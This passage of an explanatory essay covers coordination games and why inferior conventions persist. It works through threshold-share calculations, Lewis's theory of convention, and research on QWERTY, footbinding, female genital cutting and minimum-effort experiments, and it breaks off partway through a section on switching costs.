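# Coordination games and the persistence of inferior conventions: local and global influences on which norms spread

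## Coordination games and conventions

A convention is a way of acting in a recurring situation that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although another way would also have worked. Examples include driving on the right, the meanings of words, and the rule about who rings back when a telephone call drops. Economists and philosophers study conventions using coordination games, simplified models of situations where each person does best by matching what the others do. Such a game has more than one stable outcome, and one of these may be better for everybody than another. A group can therefore settle on an inferior convention and stay with it for a long time. A convention is inferior in the strict sense if everyone is worse off under it than if all had followed an available alternative. Researchers want to know why groups keep such conventions, and whether conventions spread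 from neighbour to neighbour or through something that reaches everybody at once, such as a law or a textbook.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, describes a situation in which what each person gets depends partly on what other people do. It lists the players, each player's options, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each combination of choices. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road must each keep to the left or to the right, with no time to confer. In the payoff table below, the first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff and the second is Driver 2's.

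| | Driver 2: left | Driver 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the option that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Here, each driver's best response is to keep to the same side as the other. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. This game has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random, one where both keep left and one where both keep right.

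Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, treats equilibrium as a test of predictions. If everyone believed the forecast "Driver 1 will go left and Driver 2 will go right", each driver would have a reason to do something else, and the forecast would fail. Only an equilibrium can still be a correct forecast once everyone believes it. But both-left and both-right each pass this test, and the payoffs give no reason to predict one over the other.

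An inferior convention can persist as an equilibrium because no one can gain by switching alone, even though everyone would gain if they all switched together.

### Two games with a better and a worse convention

In the driving game, neither side of the road is better than the other. The next two games, starting with Game 1, each have an old convention, A, and a better one, B.

| Game 1 | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
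|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **You play B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two incompatible file formats would fit this table. If two people use different formats, neither gains anything, and both gain more from sharing the newer format than the older one. In Game 2, by contrast, the old convention has some value even to a person whose partner has abandoned it.

| Game 2 | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
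|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **You play B** | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |

Game 2 resembles the stag hunt, an example that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, a hunter who goes after rabbits always eats something, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. In both games, A with A and B with B are equilibria.

When should a person switch from A to B? Write a for the payoff of A against A, b for A against B, c for B against A, and d for B against B. Let p be the share of the person's partners who use B, and suppose that the person must use one option with all of them and meets each equally often. The average payoffs are then:

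A yields (1 − p)a + pb

B yields (1 − p)c + pd

B is the better choice when the second line exceeds the first. Collecting terms, that happens when p(d − b) is greater than (1 − p)(a − c). The quantity a − c is what a person loses by playing B with somebody who plays A, and d − b is what a person loses by playing A with somebody who plays B. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold share:

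p* = (a − c) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

B gives the higher payoff above p*, and A gives the higher payoff below it. For Game 1 the formula gives (2 − 0) / ((2 − 0) + (3 − 0)) = 0.4, and for Game 2 it gives (3 − 0) / ((3 − 0) + (4 − 2)) = 0.6. So a person in Game 1 should switch to B once more than 40 per cent of partners use it, while in Game 2 the share must exceed 60 per cent, which is more than a small majority.

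An outcome is payoff-dominant if it is stable and gives every player more than any other stable outcome. In both games, the payoff-dominant outcome is for both players to choose B, which gives each of them 3 rather than 2 in Game 1 and 4 rather than 3 in Game 2. In a symmetric game with two options, an option is risk-dominant if it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to pick either. In Game 1, A then yields 1 on average and B yields 1.5, so B is risk-dominant. In Game 2, A yields 2.5 and B yields 2, so A is risk-dominant. B is risk-dominant exactly when its threshold share is below one half.

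The word "risk" can mislead here, because no player in these games is risk-averse. The only uncertainty is about what the partner will do. In Game 2, A is risk-dominant only because an A-player gets 2 when matched with a B-player. If that payoff were 0, the threshold would fall to 3/7, about 0.43, and B would be risk-dominant again, even though the payoffs to people who share a convention would not change.

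### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis reasoned about such thresholds in *Convention* (1969), before the current vocabulary existed. He describes a game in which two people get 3 each if they meet at the better outcome and 1 each at the worse, but lose 26 each if one particular mismatch occurs. A player should aim for the better outcome only if more than 90 per cent confident that the other will too. Lewis used the confidence an outcome requires to measure how hard it is to coordinate on it.

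His larger aim was to answer a puzzle about language. Words seem to mean what they do by convention, yet nobody ever met to agree on them, and the first speakers had no language to hold the meeting in. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement, only a recurring coordination problem and people whose expectations fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in five clauses. In paraphrase, a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if:

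1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone wants universal conformity to R, so long as all the others, or all but one, conform;
5. some rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have had the same kind of support if people had been following it instead.

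All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the clauses to allow for exceptions.

Clause 4 requires more than Nash equilibrium. A driver who keeps right wants to do so, and also wants the oncoming driver to keep right. Clause 5 reflects the idea that conventions are arbitrary. It requires only that the alternative be workable, not that it be equally good, as people often say. In one of Lewis's own meeting-place examples, the three possible conventions are worth 1.5, 1.2 and 1 to each person. So a population that plays A in Game 1 or Game 2 has a convention in his sense, even though B would be better for everyone in it.

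According to Lewis, these expectations come mostly from precedent. Someone who has driven around the United States has seen many cars keep to the right. That person can infer that an approaching driver has seen the same pattern, though probably in different cars, and also expects others to keep right. Each successful meeting adds another precedent. Precedent can be ambiguous, though. Suppose I called you yesterday and called back when the line dropped. If you call me today and the line drops again, "do what we did last time" could mean that I call back or that the original caller, now you, does.

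### How people make the first choice

Precedent cannot explain how people coordinate the first time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that they look for a focal point, an option that stands out and that they expect others to notice too. He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. Many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association, although meeting there is no more rewarding than meeting elsewhere. Myerson argues more generally that anything in a shared culture, history or environment that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead people to expect it, which gives them good reason to play it.

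An option may stand out for a trivial reason. In *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, Guala reports a laboratory game in which groups of three repeatedly chose a red or a blue button without talking. If all three matched, each earned ten tokens. The colours paid the same, but the red button was on the left, where most people look first. This accident of screen layout favoured red, which 93 of the 141 participants chose in the first round and 94 chose eight rounds later. Groups coordinated quickly because, with three people and two colours, at least two always matched, and the odd one out could see which colour to switch to.

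A focal point does not have to be a good option. Lewis remarks that an outcome can stand out by being uniquely bad. So a group that starts from whatever is conspicuous and then follows precedent may not arrive at the payoff-dominant convention.

### Does the definition hold up?

Lewis's clauses require ordinary people to know a lot. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the example). Their language is surely conventional, even though they know of no alternative. Even requiring followers to know that others conform looks too strong. People pick up shades of meaning by copying, and they can use a word in the local way without ever noticing the pattern in their own speech or anyone else's.

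Simulations also support this objection. In Barr (2004), populations of "egocentric" agents established and maintained shared symbols by interacting in pairs, without common knowledge. This shows that such a process is possible, but not that human communities work this way. Still, the objection seems right, though it leaves the theory's payoffs and equilibria unchanged. The theory would only have to drop the assumption that people reason about each other's reasoning, and could replace it with something simpler, such as a habit of doing what has worked with past partners.

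A second line of criticism concerns arbitrariness. Suppose that matching on one option pays 100 and matching on the other pays 1. If a group ends up with the first, calling its choice a mere convention seems odd. Lewis thought that a sufficiently poor alternative would drop out as a possible convention, but that leaves a cut-off somewhere between 1 and 100. O’Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, proposes a scale instead. Imagine a population in which people gradually copy whoever does better. It will drift to one convention or the other depending on where it starts, and the share of starting points that lead to a given convention is that convention's basin of attraction. If nothing more is known about the start, one can treat the sizes of the basins as probabilities and compute their entropy, the average amount of information in learning which convention won:

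H = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i)

Two equally likely conventions score 1 bit. A convention that was bound to emerge scores 0, and only a score of 0 means that it is not conventional at all. O'Connor also applies the measure to the usual order of subject, verb and object across 402 languages, which scores 1.57 bits. Six equally common orders would score 2.59. Word order is therefore quite conventional, but something favours certain orders, perhaps ease of communication or only common descent among the languages.

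In Games 1 and 2 the threshold share marks the border between the basins. A's basin covers 40 per cent of starting points in Game 1 and 60 per cent in Game 2, so both games score 0.97 bits, even though the better convention is the likelier outcome in Game 1 and the less likely one in Game 2. O'Connor allows for this by scoring single outcomes as well as whole games. A harder problem, which she concedes, is that the score depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Adding one more unlikely option raises it, so the scores are best for comparing cases described in the same way. The underlying idea that conventions can be more or less arbitrary has wide support, and Gasparri (2024), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, describes a growing consensus on it.

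*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a convention does not need a group, though this is open to dispute. In one of its cases, a doctoral student could write his programs in either of two languages. He tries Python first and sticks with it because switching would mean learning the other. His later self coordinates with his earlier self. Whether or not this counts as a convention, such a habit can hold a person to an old practice whatever the neighbours do.

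### Conventions and social norms

A social norm is a rule that people follow partly because they believe others think they should, and may punish them if they do not. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account Guala summarises, holds that a convention needs only expectations about what others will do, while a norm also involves normative expectations, about what people ought to do, which are often backed by sanctions.

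Norms typically matter where self-interest alone would lead people to break the rule. Guala illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Two cooperators get 2 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a lone cheat gets 3 while the victim gets nothing. If a norm cuts the lone cheat's payoff from 3 to 0, through guilt or a boycott, cooperation becomes a best response to cooperation and the dilemma becomes a coordination game.

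In practice, conventions and norms are hard to separate. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because a person who breaks one frustrates other people's reasonable expectations and invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert, one of his main critics, holds that the "ought" is part of a convention from the start. Valković (2018), in *Normativity in Lewis’ and Bicchieri’s Accounts of Conventions and Norms*, sides more with Lewis, arguing that a convention's normative force comes from self-interest together with independent moral principles, and that it is unclear what other kind of normative force there could be. Whichever view is right, sanctions change the payoffs. If A-players in Game 1 impose a penalty of 1 on anyone who plays B with them, c drops from 0 to −1 and the threshold share rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

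### Local and global influence

Expectations and payoffs can change through local or global influence. Local influence affects a person's choice through contact with particular people in a network, such as colleagues or trading partners. Global influence reaches all members of a group whatever their place in the network, as a law, a textbook or a broadcast may do. Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, draws this distinction in a study of physicists, who write the equations of relativity with either of two opposite sign conventions. Both give identical predictions and remain in use. Physicists are under local influence when they adopt a co-author's signs and under global influence when they adopt signs from the common culture of the field. In terms of the threshold share, local influence works through p, the share of a person's own partners who use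 B, whereas global influence can change payoffs or expectations for the whole group at once. The two influences can also push the same person towards different conventions.

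## What makes a convention inferior, and two disputed cases

The payoff tables for Games 1 and 2 show that B is the better convention. Real conventions have no such table, and people who call one inferior may mean quite different things. Two much-cited examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the binding of girls' feet in China. Some critics doubt that QWERTY was inferior, and some doubt that foot binding was a convention at all.

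### Senses of "inferior"

In the strict sense, a convention is inferior only if everyone would gain from an alternative. A single loser rules this out, so the standard is rarely met in a large society. Belloc and Bowles (2012), in *The persistence of inferior cultural-institutional conventions*, relax it slightly, requiring only that almost everyone could do better under some workable alternative.

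A weaker claim is that the total gains from switching would exceed the total losses. Suppose that nine people in a village of ten would each gain 1 and the tenth would lose 4. The total rises by 5. If each of the nine gives 0.5 to the tenth, the tenth receives 4.5 and everyone gains, so with compensation the old convention is inferior in the strict sense. Without compensation, calling it inferior depends on adding up different people's payoffs, and the tenth villager may reasonably object to doing that.

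Sometimes switching conventions would only move the advantage from one side to the other. In the standard example, which game theorists call the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the prize fight and she prefers the ballet. If the fight gives him a payoff of 3 and her 2, and the ballet gives him 2 and her 3, neither outcome is inferior to the other. Many unequal customs have this structure. A strictly inferior convention can survive with nobody defending it, but unequal customs may also last because the people who benefit from them have the power to defend them.

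Which convention is better can also depend on circumstances. Sweden drove on the left until September 1967, and for a country with little foreign traffic that was as good as driving on the right. But the rest of continental Europe drove on the right, so the Swedish rule became inferior as international traffic grew. Mackie (1996) recounts in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that visitors in Sweden and Swedes abroad caused accidents.

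All these comparisons leave out the cost of getting from one convention to the other. Suppose people play Game 1 once a year, so that life under B is worth 1 more per year than life under A, and suppose they value each year's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous year's. The whole stream of gains is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If each person must give up 12 in payoff to learn B, everyone loses by switching from A, even though B is better to live under and even if they all switch together and trust each other to do so. More patient people, who value next year at 95 per cent of this year, would put the gains at 20 and should switch. Children who have learned neither convention, and who would find B no harder to learn than A, would be better off in a society that already used B. Calling a convention inferior may therefore mean that a group should not have adopted it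 or that the group should now abandon it, and evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

### Was QWERTY the wrong keyboard?

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the keyboard famous among economists. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the arms that carry the letters, tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. The gun maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, and its mechanics more or less finished the layout. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had barely 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals were appearing that had no typebars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers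 of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

David traces this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers owned. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY a little more attractive to the next buyer, and each new machine did the same for the next learner. Because makers could rearrange keys cheaply but typists could not easily relearn, makers adapted their machines to the typists.

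David borrowed the mathematics from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who circulated a model of competing technologies in 1983 and published it in 1989. Its central assumption is increasing returns, meaning that a technology is worth more to the next adopter when more people have already adopted it. The following example uses invented numbers but keeps Arthur's logic. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and permanently choose keyboard X or keyboard Y. Half prefer X and get a value of 10 from X itself and 7 from Y, while the other half prefer Y and get the reverse. Choosing X also adds 1 for each earlier adopter of X, and choosing Y adds 1.2 for each earlier adopter of Y.

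| Arrival | Likes | Payoff from X | Payoff from Y | Users of X and Y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 10 | 7 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | Y | 8 | 10 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | X | 11 | 8.2 | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | X | 12 | 8.2 | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | Y | 10 | 11.2 | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | X | 13 | 9.4 | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | X | 14 | 9.4 | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | X | 15 | 9.4 | 6 and 2 |
| 9 | Y | 13 | 12.4 | 7 and 2 |

The ninth person likes Y but chooses X, because X is now so far ahead. Everyone after that also chooses X. By the hundredth adopter, X has 98 users, and the next person gets 108 from it if they like X and 105 if they like Y. If Y had those 98 users instead, the same two people would get 124.6 and 127.6 from Y. Everyone who arrives late is therefore worse off than if Y had won, only because five of the first seven people, and then the eighth, happened to like X. Y would have won if the first eight had had the opposite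 tastes.

The result holds only if the benefit of sharing a technology keeps growing as more people adopt it. If it levelled off early, people who like Y might go on choosing Y. The model also doesn't determine which technology is better. I could have given X the 1.2 and Y the 1, and X would still have won this run, but as the better technology. Lock-in is therefore not evidence of inferiority, and David needed separate support for his verdict that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited a rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. Its users held most of the world speed records, and US Navy trials in the 1940s suggested that the gain in efficiency would, within ten days, repay the cost of retraining a typist.

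In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined those trials and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Dvorak, who stood to gain from his patent, appears to have run the Navy experiment himself, and the two groups of typists were not treated alike. In 1956, Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government, retraining ten typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave further training to them and to ten QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Ergonomic studies put the Dvorak layout's advantage at a few per cent at most.

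Retraining at Strong's pace takes about 100 hours. A typist who types four hours a day and becomes 5 per cent faster saves around 12 minutes a day, so recovering that time takes roughly 500 working days, or about two years. That might still be worthwhile for a young typist, but it is much longer than ten days. A beginner does not have to retrain, so even a small advantage would favour Dvorak if machines and jobs were equally available.

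Liebowitz and Margolis later divided claims about path dependence, the idea that a process's outcome depends on its early history, into three degrees. In the first degree, history matters but does no harm, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know but regret it when a better option comes to light. In the third, people end up with a worse option although a better one was known and could have been reached at an acceptable cost. The distinction is useful because evidence for the harmless kind is easy to find. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the sceptics' case, complains that the doctrine starts from the truism that the past influences the future and ends at the far stronger claim that markets trap people in bad choices. But the third degree is a demanding test. A strictly inferior convention may fail it if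 nobody can organise a joint switch, or if organising one costs too much, even though everyone living under the convention would prefer the alternative.

Laboratory evidence has mostly favoured the sceptics. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for laboratory markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists" (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). This is weaker evidence about keyboards, because participants don't come to a laboratory product with years of typing habits. Simulations can show inferior conventions spreading. In Becker's *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions* (2020), 1,000 simulated agents each started with a different option, and the best option became the shared convention in only about 70 per cent of runs, even with ties spread evenly among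 the agents.

More recent work questions whether QWERTY won by accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, hold that David's article left many readers with lasting misconceptions about the keyboard. Neil Kay has argued for some years that the layout was a very good solution to the jamming problem of the 1870s, and that related layouts abroad, such as the French AZERTY, suited their own users and machines. If he is right, chance mattered less than David thought, though the layout may still not suit computers, which have no typebars to jam.

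QWERTY is clearly a coordination convention, but nobody has shown that it is inferior in the strict sense. To show that, someone would have to compare it in fair trials with an alternative that was actually available, and say whether the gain is to beginners or to typists who must relearn. An argument for switching now would also have to show that the gain exceeds the cost of retraining.

### Was footbinding a coordination convention?

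Footbinding was clearly harmful. Starting at about age six to eight, Chinese girls had their toes bent under and their feet wrapped so tightly that many could barely walk afterwards, and perhaps a tenth died. Mackie wanted to explain why families who loved their daughters did this for a thousand years and then stopped within a generation. He hoped to apply the answer to female genital cutting, the removal or injury of a girl's external genitalia for no medical reason. He was most concerned with infibulation, the most severe form, which leaves only a small opening.

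On his account, both practices rest on expectations about marriage. Parents want their children to marry and have children of their own. If families with sons will accept only brides with bound feet, parents who don't bind their daughter's feet risk her never marrying. If nearly all respectable families bind, a man's family may also suspect that an unbound bride will be unfaithful. So even families who hate the practice conform, although all would do better if nobody bound feet.

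Mackie traces the practice to emperors and other rich men with many wives and concubines, who wanted to be sure that the children were theirs. It benefited these men and harmed the women, so the original game was one of conflict. Lower-status families then copied the practice as they competed to marry their daughters to higher-status men. An ordinary man with one wife gained nothing from it, because it damaged her health, fertility and capacity for work. Mackie argues that by this stage the practice had become inferior for both men and women, though men might need better information to see it.

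The way footbinding ended fits his theory well. The Manchu rulers banned it in 1665, but the ban failed completely. From 1874, missionaries and later Chinese reformers founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. One society eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

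Mackie explains the pledges with two numbers. The smaller, k, is the size at which a group does better by giving up footbinding together, even though its children then have fewer families to marry into. The larger, t, is the number of families that must give it up before everybody else does better by following. A group of size k can keep its pledge while most people still bind. It then has a reason to recruit, since each new family widens the choice of partners, and to tell others about the harm, which lowers t. Once t falls below the size of the group, the other families in the marriage market give up footbinding too.

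A rapid end does not prove coordination, however. Hill Gates, an anthropologist whose survey Mackie saw just before publication, found that her respondents almost never remembered any campaign against footbinding. In her data, the practice was more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as spinning and weaving at home, and it declined as cheap factory goods displaced that work. Mackie replied that the campaigns could have reached villages indirectly and that families openly weighed marriage against labour. He also noted that cities gave up footbinding well before they gave up arranged marriage, which makes general modernisation a poor explanation. His reply does not refute Gates's more specific point about textile work.

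For genital cutting, Mackie relied on a small 1980 survey of Somali university students. About 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men thought the practice should end, yet 66 per cent of the women and half the men planned it for their daughters. Mackie calls this "a sure sign" of an inferior convention. It is some evidence, but students under pressure from grandmothers, or unsure what their religion required, might have answered the same way. Later events encouraged him more. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had devised a public pledge without having heard of his theory. Development agencies later built programmes around such declarations.

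### What the Sudanese data showed

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, asked what pattern a coordination game would leave behind. In their model, families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a match succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Write m for the value of a successful marriage and h for the harm of cutting, with m larger than h. One family's payoffs are:

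| | Other family cuts | Other family does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Family cuts** | m − h | −h |
| **Family does not cut** | 0 | m |

By the formula for the threshold share, not cutting pays once the share of families who do not cut exceeds

p* = (m − h) / 2m

With m = 4 and h = 1, this threshold is 0.375, so cutting persists only while more than 62.5 per cent of families do it. The threshold is below one half for any h above zero, which makes not cutting risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Families move towards cutting when the share who cut is above 62.5 per cent and away from it when the share is below. A community should therefore end up with a cutting rate near 0 or near 100 per cent, and if researchers rank many communities by cutting rate, they should see a jump somewhere in the middle.

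Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Because parents there may lie about cutting, the team looked for henna, which families put on a girl's feet when she is cut and which leaves traces on her toenails for weeks. In the summer of 2013, photographers photographed the feet of some 2,300 girls starting school, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word. One community had a rate of 100 per cent. The other 44 had intermediate rates, which rose from low to high with no jump. The team also compared three statistical models using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The score was 434 for a model in which all communities are alike, 320 for one with two types of community, and 270 for one with a separate rate for each community.

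A village could have a middling rate of cutting because it contains two marriage pools, one that cuts and one that does not. Efferson and colleagues looked for such pools by testing how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two pools with opposed norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. The researchers conclude that cutting families are not collectively stuck in a simple coordination trap, though they allow that marriage prospects matter to some of these families.

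The conclusion is rightly limited in this way, because coordination can still matter when families differ. Suppose that 40 per cent of a community's families believe their religion demands cutting and would do it whatever others did. The remaining 60 per cent can all refrain, because they exceed the 37.5 per cent threshold from the numbers above, and the rate of cutting then stays at 40 per cent. Those 60 per cent are still playing a coordination game, and if enough of them expected the others to cut, they would all cut. Communities with different shares of believers would have different rates, and differences in individual thresholds would smooth out any remaining jump.

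Other researchers explain cutting as a coordination problem without relying on the marriage market. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues argued in 2011, from research in Senegal and the Gambia, that being cut mainly wins a young woman acceptance among other women, including older women with authority over her. Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, accordingly describe the model in terms of the social penalties that uncut women face. The choice may also have more than two options. Young, in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, studies Somalia, where a milder form of cutting is replacing infibulation and could either lead to abandonment or become the new norm.

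*Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,163 adults in a community where cutting had once been a condition of marriage. Only 6.3 per cent said they wanted it for a daughter or daughter-in-law, ranging locally from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent. The true level is probably higher, since indirect questioning in 2016 had put support at 22 per cent. Myers and colleagues see little sign of a coordination norm in these figures, but the figures could equally reflect a norm that has mostly collapsed. The team concedes that a conclusive test is not yet possible because nobody has worked out how fast a convention should disappear.

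If Mackie is right, a large enough public pledge should lead the remaining families to stop cutting. If families cut for reasons of their own, a pledge may only attract those who had already decided to stop, as the University of Zurich warned when it announced the Sudanese results. Efferson told Dewedar, a journalist, that the study had not tested any intervention. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr summarise his group's later experiment, which tested films with 7,729 people in 122 Sudanese communities. In some films, characters argued about health, religion and femininity; in others, they argued about marriage prospects; and one film combined both arguments. A week later, the combined film had the clearest effect on attitudes, which suggests that neither motive fully explains why families cut.

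To count cutting as an inferior convention, researchers would have to show that families who now cut would stop if they expected enough others to stop. Neither the harm nor a high cutting rate can show this, and a one-time survey can do so only indirectly. An experiment that changed families' expectations and then measured their behavior would be much better evidence. *Does it matter what others think* (2025) reports an experiment close to this, with more than 3,000 parents in five Ethiopian regions. The parents tended to overestimate local support for cutting, and those who did were more likely to plan it. Telling a random selection of them about opposition in a nearby community lowered by 8 percentage points the share of fathers who planned to have a daughter cut. But it had no detectable effect on parents' stated beliefs about others, so it is unclear whether the fathers changed their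 plans because their expectations had changed.

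## Why people keep to a convention they would rather leave

The Ethiopian fathers who dropped plans to have a daughter cut after hearing that people nearby opposed it could have had several reasons for the original plan. They may have expected other families to go on cutting and feared for her marriage prospects. Relatives might have made trouble if she was left uncut, or the fathers might have misjudged what their neighbours wanted. A father with any of these reasons might say that he had no choice because everybody does it, but the reasons call for different remedies and lead to different behaviour.

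### The cost of moving alone

In Game 1, a person who switches to B alone goes from a payoff of 2 to 0, even if everybody knows that they would each get 3 if they switched together. If this loss is what holds people back, removing it should make them switch at once, even if nobody has learned anything new about which convention is better.

The best-known test comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, each student then received, in dollars:

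0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any effort level that the whole group shares is an equilibrium, because a student who alone goes one level higher loses 10 cents, and one who alone goes one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20.

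In groups of 14 to 16, students' effort choices varied widely at first and then fell. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. Pairs who stayed together mostly reached the highest. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, also write that small groups can coordinate on high effort, while larger ones find it virtually impossible.

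A calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a student thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain, while choosing 7 earns 1.30 if all the others do the same and 0.10 if even one does not. So 7 is better only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. A student in a pair therefore needs to be 50 per cent confident that the partner will choose 7, while a student in a group of 16 needs to be about 95.5 per cent confident in each of the fifteen others, since 0.955 to the fifteenth power is roughly 0.5.

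The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 never earned less than any other choice. 84 per cent of students chose 7 straight away, and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. When the cost was restored, effort fell again, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing the lowest level. The students understood the game equally well throughout, but fear of what the others would do was enough to keep them at an outcome that paid about half of what they could have earned.

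However, the game is harsher than most conventions because one holdout spoils the result for everybody. In Game 1, a B-player does well once 40 per cent of partners use B, so a convention with a threshold like that should be much easier to leave.

A group may also stay at a bad outcome because its members are cautious, rather than because of its history. Al-Ubaydli makes this point about a version of the stag hunt with many players, in which cautious people would drift back to the safe option wherever they started. An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by pushing the group to the better outcome for a while and then stopping. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper did this in 2006 with small groups playing a minimum-effort game. They added a bonus for high effort and later withdrew it, and the groups kept their effort up, which suggests that history had been holding them down. The large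 groups in the 1990 experiment fell back, but many of them had probably never reached the better outcome, which required everyone to choose 7. Even if each of fifteen students chooses 7 with a probability of 96 per cent, there is nearly an even chance that at least one does not.

### The cost of changing one's own ways

Even a person whose partners have all moved to B may have to learn it, buy new tools or redo old work. Let s be the one-off cost of switching in Game 1, and take somebody who looks no further than the next round. Switching from A to B pays when 3p − s is greater than 2(1 − p), which gives

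p > 0.4 + s/5

With s = 1, the share of partners who must use B before an A-player gains by switching rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With s = 3 or more, an A-player never gains by switching, even if every partner uses B. The same penalty applies to switching back, so a B-player returns to A only when p falls below 0.4 − s/5, which is 0.2 when s = 1. With s = 1, everyone therefore keeps their current convention when p is between 0.2 and 0.6.

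Jiang and Weidenholzer (2014), in *Local Interactions under Switching Costs*, find this in-between range in a model where people interact only with their neighbours. Two people whose neighbours use the same mix of conventions can each do best by keeping their own, even if one uses A and the other B, so clusters of both conventions can survive side by side. Data on newcomers who have learned neither convention could help show whether switching costs keep people on A. If they do, newcomers should adopt B at a share of B-users too low to make established members switch, whereas fear of mismatch alone would lead both groups to adopt B at the same share.

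A one-off cost matters much less to people who look ahead. If they value each year at 90 per cent of the one before, as in the earlier example, and expect p to stay constant, the total gain from switching is ten times the yearly gain of 5p − 2. The threshold then becomes 0.4 + s/50, so a cost of 1 raises it only to 0.42. Switching costs can therefore explain the survival of an inferior convention for decades only if the costs are large, or if the people who bear them are short-sighted or close to retirement.

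They can also make individuals switch when the group as a whole should have stayed. In the same example, where switching costs 12, a joint move from A to B is a mistake. But once everybody else has moved, the last A-player gets nothing by staying and 30 by switching, and so will switch despite the cost. People's willingness to follow a change is therefore poor evidence that the change was worth making.

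People may also stick with their past choices even when there is no penalty for changing. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this habit separately from the wish to match others. In their online experiment, 148 people played in 20 groups of up to twelve, including computer players. In each round, everyone chose between two options after seeing what share of the group had picked each one in the previous round. The group earned a bonus only if everyone agreed. Once a group had settled on one option, its two to four computer players switched to the other and stayed there.

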